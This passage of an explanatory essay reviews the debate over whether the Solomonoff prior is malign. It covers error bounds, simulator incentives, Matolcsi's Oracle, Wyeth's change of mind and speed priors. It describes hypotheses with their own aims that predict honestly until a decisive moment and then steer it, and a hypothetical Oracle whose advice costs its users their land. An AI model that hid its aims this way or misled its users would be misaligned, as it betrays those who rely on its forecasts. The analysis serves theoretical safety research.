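The critic says that after an hour's thought their estimate might fall anywhere from 18 to 150 bits for the third step alone, and from 18 to 100 bits for the direct program. A difference of 20 bits is enough to decide the question either way, so these estimates are too rough to answer it.

### Why the error bounds allow it

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over all steps, but not when the errors occur. In the invented example, the true source has a complexity of 500 bits, so the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most 500 bits. Giving the true bit a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss, so 25 such errors would fit within the limit. In comments on one of the forum posts, a defender of Solomonoff induction cites these bounds, and a critic answers that a hypothesis with aims could predict well for as long as necessary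 and save its errors for the moments that matter.

One deviation refutes the program that made it, but the simulators need not use all their weight at once. If programs holding half the rival's remaining weight deviated at each important decision, a 20-bit lead would take 20 decisions to shrink to even odds. At each of the early decisions, the mixture would assign the false prediction a probability of about one half.

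A sharper limit applies when the record already reveals the rules behind it. The mixture includes a hypothesis that copies M's own probabilities up to step n and then switches to a source described by a short program that can read the record. M therefore gives the true continuation at least about

2^(−K(μ | x) − K(n))

times the probability that μ gives it, up to a constant factor. Suppose K(μ | x), the length of that short program, is 15 bits and the step n takes 10 bits to describe. The rivals' combined lead at that step then can't exceed about 25 bits plus a constant, whatever universes they come from. This rules out an overwhelming lead in well-understood situations, but 25 bits would still be enough to control a prediction.

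### Could the inhabitants carry out the plan?

No program can compute the universal prior M, so beings in a computable universe who want to influence it can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Christiano answers that nobody has to run all the programs. He imagines a predictor that reasons abstractly about the prior, as mathematicians reason about infinite sums without adding every term, and those beings could reason about it the same way.

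This reply makes it less clear what the inhabitants are influencing. A predictor that someone could run would probably favour fast programs, and simulated universes are slow. The inhabitants might then influence M, which nobody can use, without influencing the predictors that people do use. Christiano notes that if the universes contained reflective oracles, one could speak literally of simulations. The predictor and its hypotheses would then belong to the same class, as in Kusum's work, so this objection would disappear. But the inhabitants would also need an uncomputable device.

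The inhabitants also need to know how their universe's output works, although they can never see it. The critic in the exchange with Christiano considers a machine with 80 instructions for its output, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. For every machine that writes a 1 somewhere, an equally simple one writes a 0 there. The critic concludes that the inhabitants can't deliberately make the next bit a 1.

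Christiano answers this last point persuasively. The inhabitants would write the whole record followed by a 1. A program that swapped ones and zeros would print the record wrongly, so the data would have ruled it out long before the important step. The uncertainty lowers the chance that any program prints the intended message, but it doesn't reverse the message. Christiano adds that the ordinary hypothesis also needs an output rule, and that few simple rules read a camera's memory. The inhabitants could write their message in many places, such as high-energy experiments or star-sized patterns of matter.

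The simplest output rules start at the beginning of time, long before any inhabitants exist. Xu points out that the camera's record also starts late, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. The inhabitants need enough control only over channels that are simple compared with those of other successful hypotheses. If a channel prints bits faster than they can work them out, they could calculate the message beforehand and broadcast it later.

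Simulating other universes would take resources that the inhabitants could use for things they value at home. Christiano suggests that they could decide at random whether to try, with a 1 percent chance of doing so. This would cut their expected use of resources by 99 percent but lower their weight by only about 7 bits. The critic objects that this is like buying a pair of shoes with a probability of 1 percent, which reduces the expected price and the expected benefit by the same proportion. Christiano replies that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the inhabitants start with odds of 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 percent of the prediction. Halving their chance of acting lowers the odds to 500 to 1, which still gives them 99.8 percent. The reply works only if they already have a large lead, which is the point in dispute.

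The inhabitants would also need to regard their actions as a way of influencing M, a fixed mathematical object that they cannot causally change. Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no civilisation reasons in this way. As with acausal trade, they would have to care about places they never observe and treat their choices as linked to what a distant predictor concludes. He suggests an alternative in which the predictor's users simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to such plans. Those civilisations would then have an ordinary causal reason to make commitments.

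Even if many civilisations tried to influence the predictions, they might want different things, and their efforts could cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with complexity, so the simplest civilisation interested in a given decision could outweigh the rest. Equally simple civilisations could also take turns. If a hundred of them each tried with a probability of 1 percent, each could expect a hundredth of the gains.

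Cancellation wouldn't necessarily make the predictions accurate. If two groups with equal weight dominate the mixture, and one writes a 1 while the other writes a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is about 50 percent, even if the ordinary hypothesis predicts a 1 with certainty. Cancellation protects the predictor mainly by giving the groups less reason to try to influence the predictions. Xu also considers the possibility that everyone foresees the problem and stops using the prior, which would leave nothing to influence. But that would remove the threat only if everyone with enough computing power noticed the problem.

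### An argument about simulations in general

David Matolcsi thinks the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction (*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, 2024). He imagines people asking an honest, highly intelligent machine, the Oracle, to predict the results of their decisions. They are in conflict with an alien civilisation and want to know whether, ten years after going to war or giving up territory, their president will approve of the choice.

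By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the Oracle reasons that other civilisations could easily simulate an Oracle at such a moment millions of times, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens', and would therefore show it an approving president if it recommended giving up the territory and a disapproving one if it recommended war. It predicts that giving up the territory is more likely to win approval, so it recommends that, and the people lose their land.

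In Matolcsi's version, the simulators get their influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's, one simulation may be enough if it has a short description. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same.

He identifies two mistakes in how people use the Oracle. The first is that its probabilities may not apply to them. A cheap simulation could contain only the Oracle and its observations, so a farmer on the border has much less reason than the Oracle to believe that he is in one. The second mistake is to ask for a probability when what matters is expected value. Suppose the chance of being in a simulation is 99.9 percent, and giving in would gain 1 unit of value there but lose 10,000 in the real world. The expected value of giving in is

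0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −9

so the people should refuse, although giving in would probably bring approval.

This remedy isn't available to standard AIXI, for which a reward of 1 counts the same whether it is in a simulation or not.

A long review in the comments on Xu's post also traces the problem to three conditions outside Solomonoff's formula: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own actions and observations. Because of the third condition, a hypothesis needs extra information to locate the observer, and the simulators can reduce the amount needed. In the review's example, a powerful being wakes up among wizards who have summoned it. The simulation hypothesis explains why the being finds itself to be the one whose decision matters, though it doesn't explain the laws of the wizards'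 world particularly well.

The third condition suggests adjusting the prior to account for the data going to a predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that Solomonoff induction can't make this adjustment by itself, and considers a version that could. That version would have a new weakness, because alien civilisations could build real predictors, feed them data that match ours, and then feed them whatever they want our predictor to expect. The adjustment wouldn't rule this out, since those data would also be going to a predictor.

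### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument. He thought that if the universal distribution gave significant weight to a simulation, people should too, so there was no attack to worry about. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), he explains that conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his view.

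The point about location changed Wyeth's view. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Under its prior, the data could come from a dust cloud, so receiving them from a robot's camera is surprising and takes extra bits to specify. People know that any process that makes inferences about their universe is part of it, and they don't find this surprising. If simulators care only about decision-makers, most of the location is specified without extra bits. Wyeth therefore thinks the prior may favour simulations for a bad reason.

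He quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who had replied to his earlier rebuttal. Suppose for simplicity that the real universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws but different starting conditions. The two descriptions then have lengths of

K(laws) + K(our starting conditions) + K(location of our planet)

K(laws) + K(their starting conditions) + K(location of the simulation)

where each later term may use what comes before it. Dai argues that the lengths are similar because the simulators and their technology arise from the starting conditions and need no separate description. He adds that a trillion simulations would then greatly outweigh the one real planet.

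That last step needs more support, because having more simulations doesn't by itself increase their combined weight. Singling out one of a trillion equally accessible simulations takes about 40 bits, so each gets about a trillionth of their combined weight. Wyeth reduces the question to whether specifying the simulators' physics takes more bits than specifying the location of our planet, and thinks either could take more.

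He still has many reservations. The simulators' universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, because a very late time may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and must care about universes they can't reach, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other simulators, but inhabitants of a computable universe have no access to M and might find it hard to reason about the others. The predictor must also be able to work out what the simulators want.

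Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. A hypothesis that the simulators intervene at a particular moment must specify that moment, and only a few moments have short descriptions (at most 1,023 have one shorter than 10 bits). As these moments pass without an intervention, the predictor learns that it isn't in a simulation of that kind. Dai suggests that simulators could restart their simulations from the latest real data, so that some always remain untouched. Wyeth's counting argument still limits how often such hypotheses can matter, but complexity grows so slowly that their influence might last for many years. He guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice, but he doesn't know whether the question has any practical importance.

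### What would settle the dispute

The claim that the universal prior is malign can't hold for every universal machine. On a machine with a one-bit instruction for the true source, that source has half the weight from the start. If the source is deterministic, M never gives the true next bit a probability below one half, so no simulators can control a prediction. Another machine could have a one-bit instruction for a universe of simulators. A proof of the claim would therefore have to begin by choosing a machine, and, as with dogmatic priors, someone would have to say which machines count as natural.

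Xu suggests choosing the machine at random, or by a precise historical detail that simulators would need a lot of computation to reproduce. The simulators then couldn't concentrate on users whose machine favours them, which would remove 20 to 30 bits of the advantage he estimates. But this assumes the simulators can't predict the choice and don't coordinate across universes.

Once a machine is fixed, the next task would be to define which programs count as influenced by agents. One could then compare the total weight of the influenced programs that match the data with the total weight of the other programs that match it. Totals are needed because many programs with small weights could together outweigh the shortest one. The comparison would also need a precise account of what the inhabitants know, how they choose, and how the predictor's user acts on the forecast. Reflective oracles would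 let the predictor and the inhabitants reason about each other without contradiction, but the results might depend on which oracle they share. A more modest theorem could bound the error at important moments, perhaps by showing that ordinary data make K(μ | x) small.

The original argument may not apply to predictors with a time limit. Life has to evolve in the rival's universe before it can simulate ours. If the rival therefore has to run 10^30 times longer than the ordinary hypothesis, it loses about 100 bits under a speed prior, one for each doubling of its running time. That would more than erase its 20-bit lead. But a universe with very fast agents could still have an advantage, as Xu notes.

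A fixed time limit is stricter. A program that may take at most n³ steps to print n symbols has 10^18 steps to print the first million. That is enough to update a million Game of Life cells a trillion times, which is probably far too little for a civilisation to evolve and study other universes. But the limit also excludes a detailed simulation of our own universe, so the predictor would have to rely on programs that take shortcuts.

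One of those shortcuts could be a program that searches for good predictors and uses what it finds. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument that even very fast programs could be malign, because the search may produce a slower program with aims of its own. In the comments on Wyeth's post, a defender of time-limited induction points out that it keeps the usual error bound relative to every program within its limits. That bound covers only the total error, so a short, fast program with its own aims could predict well until an important decision. A time limit can exclude simulated civilisations, but ruling out every program with its own aims would require a separate proof.
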